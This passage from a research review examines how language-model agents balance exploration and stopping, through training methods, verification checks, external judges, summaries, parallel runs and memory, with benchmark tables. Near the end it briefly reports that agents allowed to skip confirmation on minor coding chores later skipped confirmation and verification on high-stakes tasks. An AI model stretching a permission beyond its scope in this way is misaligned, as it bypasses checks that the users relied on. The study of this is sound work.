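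Both additions mattered, at least for some models. When Choi and colleagues only cut the runs at the golden step, Qwen3-8B made 26–31% fewer calls, but Ministral's calls barely changed. Cutting every run halfway instead of at the golden step reduced Ministral's calls by 54% but lowered its score from 35.8 to 29.7 out of 50, replacing over-search with premature commitment.

JET can also correct a problem caused by training on a stronger model's runs. Choi and colleagues trained both small models on 1,000 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, first in full and then shortened by JET. For the last row, they applied JET again to the trained agent's own runs.

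| Training | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-8B calls | Ministral score | Ministral calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 18.1 | 35.8 | 14.7 |
| Full Claude runs | 37.1 | 22.7 | 35.1 | 23.7 |
| Shortened Claude runs | 35.9 | 16.7 | 36.9 | 19.1 |
| Second round on its own runs | 35.1 | 12.9 | 34.6 | 13.0 |

The full training runs made both models search longer, but only Qwen3-8B's answers improved. After training, Ministral reached the 30-step limit on about 40% of questions, and it sometimes failed to give a valid answer even when the harness required one.

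Shortening the runs kept most of Qwen3-8B's improvement on this benchmark but lost about a third of the improvement on a second. The second round saved many more calls but lowered scores further. JET only shortens its examples, so it can't train an agent to continue when it would otherwise stop too soon. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Rewarding exploration

*Look Before You Leap*, published in May 2026, takes the opposite approach. It describes the main fault as "premature exploitation", which means acting on prior knowledge before learning how an unfamiliar environment works. The researchers tested agents on household chores, science experiments and crafting in three text-based worlds.

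They measured exploration with Exploration Checkpoint Coverage:

coverage = checkpoints the agent discovered ÷ all checkpoints

A checkpoint is a place, an object or a possible action, such as opening a drawer. A program takes the list of checkpoints from the game's internal data and checks the agent's run against it, so no language model has to judge the result.

The researchers gave each agent up to 100 steps to explore without a task. The agent then summarized what it had learned, and a separate Qwen3-4B agent used that summary to carry out tasks. The last column shows how much the summary changed the second agent's success rate, in percentage points.

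| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training only on tasks made both small models explore less. In one run, a model trained this way looked at the room once and declared itself done, although it wrote in its summary that it needed to explore. But these models were trained to complete tasks and tested without one, so their low coverage doesn't prove that they would stop as early during a task.

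When the explorers had only ten steps, their summaries made the other agent succeed less often than it did without them. Claude Opus 4.5's result suggests that the lack of exploration was much less severe in a strong model from late 2025.

To teach small models to explore, the researchers added exploration runs to reinforcement learning, one for every five task runs. Task runs earned a reward for success, and exploration runs earned a reward equal to their coverage. The training compared each run with others from the same starting point and reinforced those that did better than average.

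| Model and training | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

About half or more of the improvement came without a separate exploration phase. In failed runs, agents trained on both kinds of run repeated actions 24.9% of the time instead of 63.4%, and recovered from 20.1% of errors, while agents trained only on tasks recovered from none.

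One pair of runs shows how learning the rules helps. The task was to cool a mug in a fridge and put it on a coffee machine. An agent with a detailed summary went to the fridge, cooled the mug and finished in seven steps. An agent with a poor summary tried to cool the mug while away from the fridge and repeated the command until it reached the 100-step limit.

Too much weight on exploration lowered success rates. In the household tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded 49.7% of the time after training only on exploration, 84.6% after training only on tasks and 90.5% with the five-to-one mix. These rates don't account for the steps spent exploring first. Rewarding coverage reduces premature commitment, but it may teach an agent to look at things its task doesn't require.

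### Why both aims can be right

JET trains Qwen3-8B to make shorter searches, while *Look Before You Leap* trains a similar model, Qwen3-4B, to explore more. Their aims differ mainly because they train for different tasks.

An agent answering a question about software starts with a clear target. Much of its existing programming knowledge applies, and reading another file seldom changes how the tools work. Once it has read the relevant code, further calls add little to the answer but require more computation, because the model has to process the growing record of its search at every step.

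In the text worlds, the agent may not know which actions work. For example, it has to stand next to the fridge to cool something. Learning this affects every later attempt, and an agent that doesn't learn it can waste the rest of its budget. Exploring first doesn't lower the success rate, and a summary of what the agent learned can help with a task it hasn't seen yet.

Either method could worsen results on the other task. An agent rewarded for coverage might read hundreds of irrelevant files to answer a question about one function. An agent trained by JET in a text world could learn to give up at the best point of a run in which it never discovered the necessary rule.

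### Choosing a method from the agent's behaviour

Before changing an agent, a developer can test when it stops on a sample of its own runs. The developer can force an answer after each step to see whether the agent continued after its answers stopped improving, and can make it continue past the point where it would normally answer to see whether it stopped too soon.

| What the tests show | Try first | Training to consider |
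|---|---|---|
| Answers stop improving long before the agent commits | A harness rule that ends the search | JET |
| Success rises when the agent has to continue | A required period of exploration | Rewards for both coverage and task success |
| Both, on different questions | Probability estimates or scores for the next action | Pairs that differ in one decisive fact |
| Neither an earlier nor a later stop helps | Better searches or better use of the evidence | Training in those skills |

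The third pattern is easy to miss in averages. If an agent makes ten unnecessary calls on half its questions and stops ten calls too soon on the other half, its average number of calls is exactly right. A rule that shortens every run would cut unnecessary calls on the first half, but on the second half the agent would stop with even less of the evidence it needs. The developer should test easy and hard questions separately, and repeat the tests after each change.

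The choice also depends on how serious an error would be. On the software questions, JET's second round of training gave up some quality to save many calls, which may suit a tool that answers thousands of routine questions a day. If a wrong answer would do serious harm, a developer might keep the longer searches even though many of their steps turn out to be unnecessary.

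## Adding a verification step before the answer

When a wrong answer would do serious harm, a developer can also add a step that checks the agent's work before it commits to an answer. The check can run inside the agent's loop or in separate software, and it can test either the answer or the search that led to it.

### Two kinds of check

An answer check tests whether the proposed answer follows from the evidence the agent already has, while a completeness check tests whether the agent has searched enough. In the earlier example of buying the cheapest suitable laptop, the agent might propose one from the first of 20 pages. An answer check would confirm that the laptop meets the requirements, and the agent would buy it. A completeness check would find that the agent has looked at only one page and send it back to look at more.

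An answer check can also lead to more searching, because an agent whose answer lacks support may look for some. But once the agent can support one answer, the check doesn't prompt it to search further, even if a better answer exists.

One reliable page is enough to verify some answers, such as Budapest as Michael Curtiz's birthplace. An answer that includes "cheapest", "all" or "none" is harder to support, because it depends on things the agent may not have seen. If the answer names the cheapest laptop, a strict answer check would require proof that no cheaper one exists, which makes it a completeness check as well.

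Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are right, 25 are wrong in a way the agent could detect from its own evidence, and 15 are wrong but fit everything the agent has seen. A perfect answer check catches the 25 but none of the 15. A completeness check can catch the 15, but it also sends back any of the 60 right answers that the agent reached without a full search. The added accuracy may not be worth the extra searching, so a completeness check needs a sensible standard for how much searching is enough.

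### A completeness check for shopping agents

Li, Epperson and colleagues built CAVEAT-Harness for their simulated marketplaces, where agents often bought the first acceptable product. It adds two components to BrowserUse, an open-source harness for agents that use web browsers.

The first component is a task specification. Before browsing, the model turns the user's request into a list of requirements, preferences and any priorities the user stated. The list stays the same throughout the run.

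The specification addresses a fault that the researchers call objective drift, in which an agent adds a priority the user never mentioned. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol for products that were best on two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, and changed only the order in which the request mentioned them. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and in 41 of 50 with the order reversed.

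The second component is a verification tool that the agent can call before it buys anything. To get approval, the agent has to meet several conditions:

- It must show that it has covered every available option, by quoting the total number of products from the page. If the page gives no total, the agent must go through every numbered page without changing its search, filters or sorting.
- It must settle any missing or conflicting fact that the decision depends on.
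- It can rule out a product only if the product fails a requirement, or if another suitable product is at least as good on every preference and better on one.

The first condition is a completeness check, and the other two are answer checks. The tool uses the user's request and what the agent finds by browsing, and it has no access to the hidden catalogue or the correct answer.

The researchers also tested agents that had only instructions, without the specification or the tool. The instructions described the same behaviour, including inspecting every option and looking for visible proof that none had been missed. The table shows how often agents bought the best product when the marketplace used all eight sales techniques. Terra ran at low reasoning effort and Sol at high.

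| Version | GPT-5.6 Terra, about 70 products | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2,112 products |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| With instructions | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| With the specification only | – | 6.7% |
| With the verification tool only | – | 66.7% |
| With both (CAVEAT-Harness) | 66.7% | 80.0% |

### More steps or better steps

Any change that makes an agent work longer might improve its results, so the version with instructions serves as a control. It took 1.9 times as many steps as BrowserUse alone, compared with 2.3 times for the full harness. The instructions produced about 70% of the extra steps, but only a third of the improvement on the smaller catalogue and a sixth on the larger one. Most of the benefit must have come from how the agent used its steps.

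Exploration still mattered, because similar numbers of steps can cover very different numbers of products. Li, Epperson and colleagues found that having the tool available could lead an agent to search more broadly before calling it, probably because the agent expected to need proof of coverage. The instructions called for the same proof but left the agent to decide whether it had enough.

The results for the separate components support this explanation. Without the harness, Sol failed on the large catalogue because it stopped on the first page. A precise specification can't help an agent compare products it has never seen, and adding the specification alone barely improved the result.

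The samples are small. Each version ran three times on each of five large-catalogue tasks, so the percentages represent 2 successes in 15 runs with instructions, 1 with the specification, 10 with the tool and 12 with both. The difference between 10 and 12 could easily be due to chance, though the one between 2 and 10 probably isn't. Even so, these results come from only five tasks in one simulated shop, and the researchers had designed the harness after studying failures in that shop. In a short test on four tasks in a lodging marketplace, Terra's success rate rose from 16.7% to 50.0%, or from 2 to 6 of 12 runs.

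The harness took 2.6 times as long as BrowserUse alone, but it may still save effort for a user who needs the best product. If the average increase in steps applies to the smaller catalogue, Terra took about 60% fewer steps per purchase of the best product with the harness, because many more of its runs succeeded.

This kind of completeness check works because a shop can show how many products it has. On the open web, an agent needs another way to decide when to stop.

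### Training a smaller model to use the harness

CAVEAT-Harness helped Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, only slightly. On 16 tasks with about 70 products each, the model bought the best product in 2 of 48 runs (4.2%) with CAVEAT-Harness and never with BrowserUse.

Li, Epperson and colleagues then trained the model in two stages to produce CAVEAT-27B. In the first stage, the model learned from successful runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol used the harness in a separate, simpler shop. These examples taught it to follow the specification, call the tool and give valid browser commands.

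Examples from a strong model seldom show how to recover from a weaker model's mistakes, because the strong model seldom makes them. In the second stage, the researchers let the smaller model shop for laptops. At each point it reached, including those it reached by mistake, they had Sol generate the next action, and they trained the smaller model on these actions.

With the harness, CAVEAT-27B bought the best product in 11 of 48 runs (22.9%). None of these test tasks involved laptops, but they took place in the same shop as the second stage of training. In the lodging marketplace, which was not part of its training, the model succeeded in 2 of 12 runs, compared with none for the original model. Training helped the model follow the procedure, but it still failed in more than three quarters of runs.

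### Checking answers against saved evidence

*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), an ICLR 2026 conference paper, tested a workflow built around an answer check. Its benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions that don't reveal how to find the answer. A typical question in older collections might be "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", which lists the steps in order. The WebDetective question is just "Who is Kane Cornes's father?"

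The agent searches a modified copy of Wikipedia in which each name along the intended path stays hidden until the agent visits the page before it. The agent has to find Kane's brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, then Nicole's husband Graham, and work out that Graham is Kane's father.

The researchers score the evidence separately from the answer. A run has sufficient evidence if the agent visited every page on the path, if the model could fill any gaps from memory when asked about them directly, or if another model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited. Because the model's memory counts, sufficiency doesn't measure exploration alone. A related search score gives further credit to agents that combine a short search with their own knowledge to reach the right answer.

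Another score measures how well the agent used its evidence. It combines two shares using their harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low:

- the share of runs with sufficient evidence that ended in a right answer
- the share of attempted answers that were right and had sufficient evidence.

DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, had sufficient evidence in 61.5% of runs but answered only 20% of questions correctly. It therefore failed in at least 41.5% of runs despite having enough evidence. Even GPT-5 had sufficient evidence for 79% of questions and answered 50.5% correctly. Both models made many errors that an answer check might catch.

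The researchers' workflow, EvidenceLoop, runs three agents in parallel for up to three rounds and passes a summary of their findings to the next round. It saves and numbers every item they retrieve. An agent that proposes an answer must break it into separate claims and link each one to a saved item. A verifier then checks that the items support the claims, that the claims support the answer, and that the answer addresses the question. If the verifier rejects the answer, the agent gets feedback and can continue; otherwise, all searching stops.

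| Model, without → with EvidenceLoop | Sufficient evidence | Search score | Use of evidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5% → 61.5% | 65.5 → 62.5 | 15.55 → 23.79 | 20.0% → 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 61.0% → 68.0% | 65.5 → 71.5 | 16.36 → 25.00 | 20.5% → 28.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 55.5% → 62.0% | 60.5 → 63.5 | 17.97 → 19.70 | 19.0% → 23.5% |

EvidenceLoop improved the use of evidence with all three models, and it improved exploration with all but the original DeepSeek-R1. A change of five points is only ten questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance, although all three models gave more right answers with EvidenceLoop.

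Verification doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement in searching. Removing the verifier from the version with DeepSeek-R1-0528 lowered the search score from 71.5 to 68.6. Removing the saved evidence instead lowered it to 63.0, below the single agent's score. The use-of-evidence score stayed above 23 in both cases, so much of the gain in that score may have come from the parallel agents and repeated rounds, which also gave EvidenceLoop more chances to search than a single agent had.

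Stopping at the first accepted answer works for WebDetective because each question has one answer and a chain of facts that proves it. The same rule would fail in CAVEAT's shops if the verifier accepted the first laptop that met the user's requirements.

An answer check also does nothing until the agent proposes an answer. Some models on WebDetective stopped searching after a few failed searches and kept responding that no more information existed, even when told to continue. One had found Kane's brother Chad but still did not open Chad's page. A completeness check could at least identify the unopened page.

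### Evidence the agent never retrieved

A pilot study of another design shows how poor searching limits what a check can achieve. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) tested an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B on five MuSiQue questions that each required four linked facts. The agent searched 20 paragraphs per question.

The checks were mostly simple program rules that required no model calls, such as rejecting an empty answer or a place name in reply to a "who" question. Some versions also used a language model to judge whether the evidence supported the answer.

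Without checks, the agent did not answer in any of its ten runs. Five runs ended at a 12-step limit. The other five had no limit, and the agent repeated the same tool call until the model's provider cut it off. With the program rules, the agent answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. These ten runs were two identical runs on each of five questions, so the agent answered four of the five questions correctly.

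The comparison doesn't show that verification caused the improvement. The version with checks also had a rule against repeating an action, which could have stopped the loop by itself. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the checks and the rule separately.

In this study, the agents retrieved on average only 67% of the paragraphs they needed, and they found all of them in a quarter of runs. A verifier can't read paragraphs the agent never retrieved. It may reject a right answer for lack of evidence, but the agent still has to find that evidence. The agents often typed whole sentences into a keyword search tool, so better queries would have helped more than a stricter check.

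Checking each step separately can also miss an error in how the steps fit together. One question asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of North America for England. Using a plan that split the question into smaller ones, the agent correctly found a birthplace in Mexico, then picked the wrong navigator, which led it to James Cook. Each intermediate answer passed the check because it was the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. The agent kept searching for the last step until its budget ran out.

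### A judge that can reopen the search

An agent may also end its run without using the checks available inside it. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, put the check in separate software. Their agent ran on GPT-5.5 and tried to improve a model that predicts how much land burns in different parts of the world.

A monitoring program starts the agent and waits for it to finish a piece of work. It then sends a summary of the evidence to a judge, another instance of GPT-5.5. Depending on the judge's decision, the program does nothing, sends the agent a correction, or restarts a run that the agent had ended. Instructions given at the start can't restart a run, because the agent no longer reads them once the run has ended.

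The program blocked the agent from stopping early in two recorded runs. In one, it made the agent test untried combinations of changes, then accepted the agent's conclusion that the original fire model was still the best choice. The extra tests ruled out alternatives that could have been better. In the other, the agent tried to stop with a version whose score differed from the original's by no more than random variation, and the program made it keep working.

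The same system also checked answers. The agent had produced two fire models with nearly equal overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767. The higher-scoring model lowered the score for northern forests by 0.086, while the other lowered it by only 0.004, so the judge rejected the first and accepted the second. The agent didn't need to search further, because the evidence against the higher-scoring model was already available.

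Srinivasan and Paragiri first tried a simpler approach, adding a paragraph that told the agent to borrow ideas from other fields. The agent combined several ideas sooner, but it still stopped after one shallow pass. Their evidence for the external program consists of individual runs, so it doesn't show how often the program improves results. The judge used the same model as the agent, so it may have missed some of the same problems.

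How useful an external judge is depends on the standard it applies. In the research case studies described earlier, a separate model instance could approve ending the 48-hour exploration period early, and the agents still settled too soon. Verification was easier with CAVEAT's tool because the agent could show its coverage by quoting a number from the page.

### Checking a diagnosis while limiting tests

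More exploration can be expensive, as when a doctor orders scans and laboratory tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and testing cost on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent starts with a few sentences about a patient. It can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, and another model reveals each finding only when the agent asks for it. Each visit costs $300, and test prices are based on those of a US health system.

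Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five roles. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses the tests that best distinguish between them. A third, the Challenger, looks for contradicting evidence and suggests tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks for errors and inconsistencies. The panel commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a set threshold.

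The Challenger performs an answer check that can also call for more exploration, but only for tests that might change the diagnosis. The role that controls costs works against over-search. These are the results with OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025:

| Version | Right diagnoses | Average testing cost |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
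| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With a single panel and no budget, the small rise in accuracy could be due to chance, but the 40% fall in cost was statistically clear. o3 alone had therefore been ordering many tests that added little. Combining several panels produced a statistically clear gain in accuracy. Most other models also became more accurate with MAI-DxO, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points.

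A better question can replace a long search, as in the case of a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in the hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a few targeted tests confirmed the diagnosis at a total cost of $795.

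It's unclear how much of the saving came from the Challenger or any other check. When o3 worked alone, its instructions said to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention cost. Simply telling it that tests were expensive might have saved some of the money.

Microsoft published a newer study of the system in *Science* on October 22, 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports accuracy of 83% on the difficult cases and 80% on a separate set of emergency cases. Doctors got 36% of the difficult cases right with reference materials and 22% without, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). They got 47% of the emergency cases right.

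Reports of the savings differ. 박 writes that MAI-DxO reduced estimated testing costs to a half or a third of those of existing systems, while 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares them with doctors' costs. It also attributes much of the improvement in diagnosis to stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and says the orchestrator added to that improvement. Comparisons with doctors can't separate these two effects, so the 2025 results for o3 are more informative about what the orchestrator contributes.

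## Adding memory, summaries or parallel runs

A verification step judges a search after the agent has done much of it, but a developer can also change what the agent remembers while it searches. By default, an agent's only record of its search is the growing conversation. A developer can add external memory, a record outside the conversation that the agent can read back, such as EvidenceLoop's numbered store of evidence. A developer can also divide the budget among several short runs, each starting with an empty conversation.

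### How a long conversation hides what the agent has tried

A conversation contains everything the agent has tried, but it doesn't list what is left to try. To detect a repeat, the model has to compare its next search with all the earlier ones. If the conversation grows too long for the model to read, the harness may also drop the oldest steps.

*The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, May 2026) described the effects on agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One agent had to find a city by first identifying a person who had gone to California in the gold rush. It kept switching between two rewordings of the question and used all ten rounds without getting any further. Another agent had to say who performed at a birthday concert. It searched once, didn't find the name and declared the question unanswerable.

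A record of visited options, open questions and results could make an agent explore for longer by reminding it of what it hasn't looked at. It could also make the search less repetitive without making it longer. If four of an agent's ten searches are repeats, replacing them with new ones raises the number of different searches from six to ten. Or the record could show that nothing is left to try, so the agent stops sooner. The success rate can rise in all three cases, so it can't show which one happened.

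*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) trains an agent's memory and its exploration together, because an agent needs memory to tell behaviours it has exhausted from ones it hasn't tried. The training signal includes a direct measure of exploration, which is how much of a program's code the agent has caused to run. The trained agent explored about as deeply as a closed commercial model while using fewer tokens.

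### Replacing the history with summaries

JafariRaviz and colleagues tested summaries with Qwen2.5-7B on their three tasks with traps. At regular intervals, they replaced the conversation so far with a summary. In HillSearch, the summary sorted the queried points by position and listed the gaps between them. In TreeSearch, it gave the best point so far and the unvisited points the agent could query next. In MaxSatSearch, it repeated the best setting and showed which switches the agent had nearly always left in the same position.

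These are the average scores with 48 queries:

| Task | No summary | Every 24 queries | Every 16 | Every 12 | Every 8 | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| MaxSatSearch | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Every schedule helped on every task, and the best one closed about half the gap to the simple rule. Every run had 48 queries, so the model must have used its queries better rather than explored for longer. The scores don't show how many new areas it reached.

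The gain may come from the content of the summaries rather than the shorter conversation. The summaries contained no new facts, but they listed gaps and options that the model would otherwise have had to find itself, and they included a prompt to consider whether it was stuck. A test that added the same summaries without deleting the history would separate these effects. The results cover only one small model from 2024.

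### Splitting one budget over several runs

JafariRaviz and colleagues also divided the 48 queries equally among two, three or four independent runs and kept the best value that any of them found. Averaged over the ten model set-ups, the scores were:

| Task | One run | Two runs | Three runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| TreeSearch | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
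| MaxSatSearch | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

GPT-5's score on TreeSearch rose from 0.63 with one run to 0.94 with four. The score fell with splitting in 8 of the 90 comparisons. GPT-5 did slightly worse on MaxSatSearch with three or four runs than with one.

The gain on TreeSearch doesn't require the model to explore any differently within a run. Take the earlier example of an agent that picks a gateway at random and follows one chain. With twelve queries, it scores 1 in a good chain and 0.2 in a trap. Half the gateways are good, so the chance that at least one of four runs picks a good one is 15/16. The expected score is

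15/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.2 = 0.95

Restarting limits how many queries the agent can waste in any one trap. It also leads the agent to try more branches, though each run is shallower.

### Why the gain shows that the single run was poor

JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting queries across separate runs can't beat the best possible single run. The separate runs make at most 48 queries in total, so one run could make them all and find the same best value. In HillSearch and MaxSatSearch, it could make them in any order. In TreeSearch, each run's points connect back to the root, so a single run could visit one run's points and then the next's. A single run can also use early results to choose later queries, which separate runs can't do for each other.

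The gains therefore show that the models' single runs fell short of what 48 queries allow. Without a gain, the single runs could still have been poor, because a model can explore badly in both setups.

A second theorem describes when splitting helps an imperfect agent. It assumes that the chance of success rises more slowly than the budget:

q(x) = c × x^α, with α between 0 and 1

where x is a run's budget and c is a constant. Splitting the budget among p runs helps if

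1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x)

Splitting a budget across several shorter runs helps when a single full-length run usually fails. For example, suppose quadrupling a run's budget doubles its chance of success. If a full run succeeds 30% of the time, a quarter-length run succeeds 15% of the time, and at least one of four quarter-length runs succeeds 48% of the time. But if a full run succeeds 95% of the time, at least one of the four shorter runs succeeds only 92% of the time.

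The assumption fails when the deciding evidence comes late. Splitting the 48 queries on TreeSearch among eight runs would give each run six, too few to reach the end of a good chain, so no run could score above 0.47. Splitting also requires a way to pick the best result. These tasks return a score for every query, but an agent researching a question may end up with four different answers and no score to choose between them.

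### A record of the map and the tasks

Park and colleagues tested giving the agent an explicit record on their grid maps. The harness listed the cells the agent had visited, the reachable cells it had yet to visit, and the tasks it had found or completed, with their prerequisites. Without this record, the agent had to work out that information from the conversation.

| Model | Record | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Steps in successful runs |
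|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |

The exploration error, the share of moves that wasted a chance to explore, fell by more than 80% for both models. The exploitation error fell by 47% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-4.1. Successful runs also became more than a quarter shorter, so the record made exploration less repetitive. The true saving in steps may be larger, because the successful runs with the record probably included harder maps.

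Much of these models' trouble evidently came from failing to keep track of what they had seen. But an agent given a list of unvisited cells also no longer has to work out where it can usefully go, which is part of the task. Software can make such a list for a small map or a folder of files, but not for the open web.

### Facts, open questions and searches that have run dry

For questions about documents, a model needs to write the record. After each search, Kausik and colleagues used a separate call to GPT-4o-mini to update a list of up to six facts and open questions. The agent saw this record instead of its earlier conversation. They also tested agents with no history to measure how much the record contributed.

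The table shows accuracy on MuSiQue. IRCoT alternates sentences of reasoning with searches, and MemGPT gives the model tools for editing its own memory.

| Harness | No history | Full history | Record in free text | Record in fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 9.0% | 14.4% | 25.9% | 21.1% |
| ReAct | 12.2% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 30.1% |
| MemGPT | 30.6% | 31.4% | 34.4% | 29.6% |

Across four harnesses and three sets of questions, the free-text record gave better results than the full history in ten of twelve cases and slightly worse results in two. On questions about software, IRCoT did better with no history (31.7%) than with the full history (27.3%), which suggests that the long history hurt its performance.

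The record's format also mattered. When the model had to fill in fixed fields, 38–57% of its open questions contained a phrase such as "no evidence", even when the documents held the answer. After reading such a record, an agent might not search for answers it could still find.

Kausik and colleagues also built an exhaustion gate, a harness rule that makes the agent answer when its searches stop returning much new material. The rule compares the wording of the latest search with that of recent ones and calculates what share of the returned passages is new. It takes effect when, for several rounds, the searches have been similar and most of the passages had been returned before. With IRCoT on the software questions, the gate cut token use by 39% and raised accuracy.

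Asking the model itself whether the search had stalled worked badly. With cautious instructions, the agent used 159% more tokens. With neutral ones, it stopped too early and accuracy fell by 5 points. The gate can only shorten a search, so it doesn't help an agent that stops after one attempt. The researchers measured accuracy and tokens but not exploration depth, so their results don't show whether the record made agents search longer.

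### Training an agent to plan its exploration and take notes

*Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, May 2026) covers both agents' behaviour and their success. In the study, agents wrote two extra fields at every step. In the exploration field, the agent states what it needs to find out and which actions might reveal it, and in the memory field it summarizes what it has learned. It reads both before its next step.

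Simply telling agents to try alternatives in unfamiliar situations was unreliable. On a test of controlling Android phones, it lowered the success rate in 8 of 12 combinations of model and training method. Hua and colleagues therefore added a reward for useful exploration. In simplified form, it is

reward = max(value of the current notes, γ² × value of the notes after the next observation)

A second model estimates each value from how strongly such notes correlate with success. The discount γ² reflects the two steps that exploring takes, one to see something new and one to use it. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the notes after looking are worth 0.8, the second term is about 0.65. Looking is then worthwhile if the current notes are worth 0.5, but not if they are worth 0.7. This comparison resembles the value-of-information rule.

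The researchers also taught the agents to undo an action, for example by pressing a back button, so that a failed experiment would not ruin the run. Their 8-billion-parameter agents succeeded on 76.0% of household tasks and 82.1% of phone tasks, compared with 61.3% and 61.0% for LAMER, an earlier method for training agents to explore.

The amount of exploration rose early in training and then levelled off. The finished agents took at most ten more steps on average than agents trained with other methods, so exploration became somewhat longer in this case. The increase can't be attributed to the memory field alone, because the reward and the training on undoing actions changed at the same time.

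### When memory replaces looking

Memory can also give an agent a reason not to explore. In *Experience Rot* (November 2026), Xu, Yin and colleagues had six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, use a calendar and other simple tools. Each agent completed two similar tasks in turn. Between the tasks, the researchers sometimes changed a detail of the tool without telling the agent, such as renaming the "attendees" field to "guests". The tool still accepted requests in the old form but ignored the outdated field.

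Agents that hadn't done an earlier task searched the documentation before acting in 70–100% of runs where they needed it. Agents that had done one did so in at most 6%, whether or not the tool had changed since. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, the success rate was 63% without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Skipping the search was therefore efficient when the tool hadn't changed, but premature when it had.

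More experience made the problem worse. In a related test, the success rate after a change fell from 46% for agents with experience from one earlier task to 26% for agents with experience from ten. Telling agents to read back what the tool had stored and correct any mismatch raised the success rate to 91% when the documentation was complete. Agents given this instruction also made more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience.

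Habits can spread in the same way. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.6. When users asked an agent to skip confirmation on minor coding chores, its notes led it to skip confirmation and verification on later high-stakes tasks.

The benefit of memory may also depend on the model. In *REM* (2026), stored experience helped moderately capable coding agents but lowered the scores of the strongest ones by several points. The comparison included only one run per model and measured only success.

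### Lessons that rule out too much

Reflexion, a method from 2023, has an agent write down lessons after each attempt and read them before the next one. In October 2026, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, compared it with simply keeping the full record of earlier attempts. The agents played 20 new games whose rules they had to discover. These are the average scores over all attempts:

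| Model | No memory | Reflexion | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 31.9 | 40.4 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 | 48.8 | 48.2 |

Both kinds of memory helped. Kimi K3 did better with the full record, while Claude Opus 5 did about equally well with either. Li, Qiu and colleagues attribute the advantage of full records to the original evidence they keep, which lets an agent revise a wrong conclusion. In a gem-making game, an agent with another kind of memory tried a single combination of ingredients and failed. It then stored a rule that excluded many untried combinations, including one that would have worked.

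In games that stayed the same, agents varied their approach less than the three best human players in each game. Successive attempts had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for those players. After a worse attempt, the human players set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The human figures come from the top performers among 21–30 people, so they don't describe a typical player.

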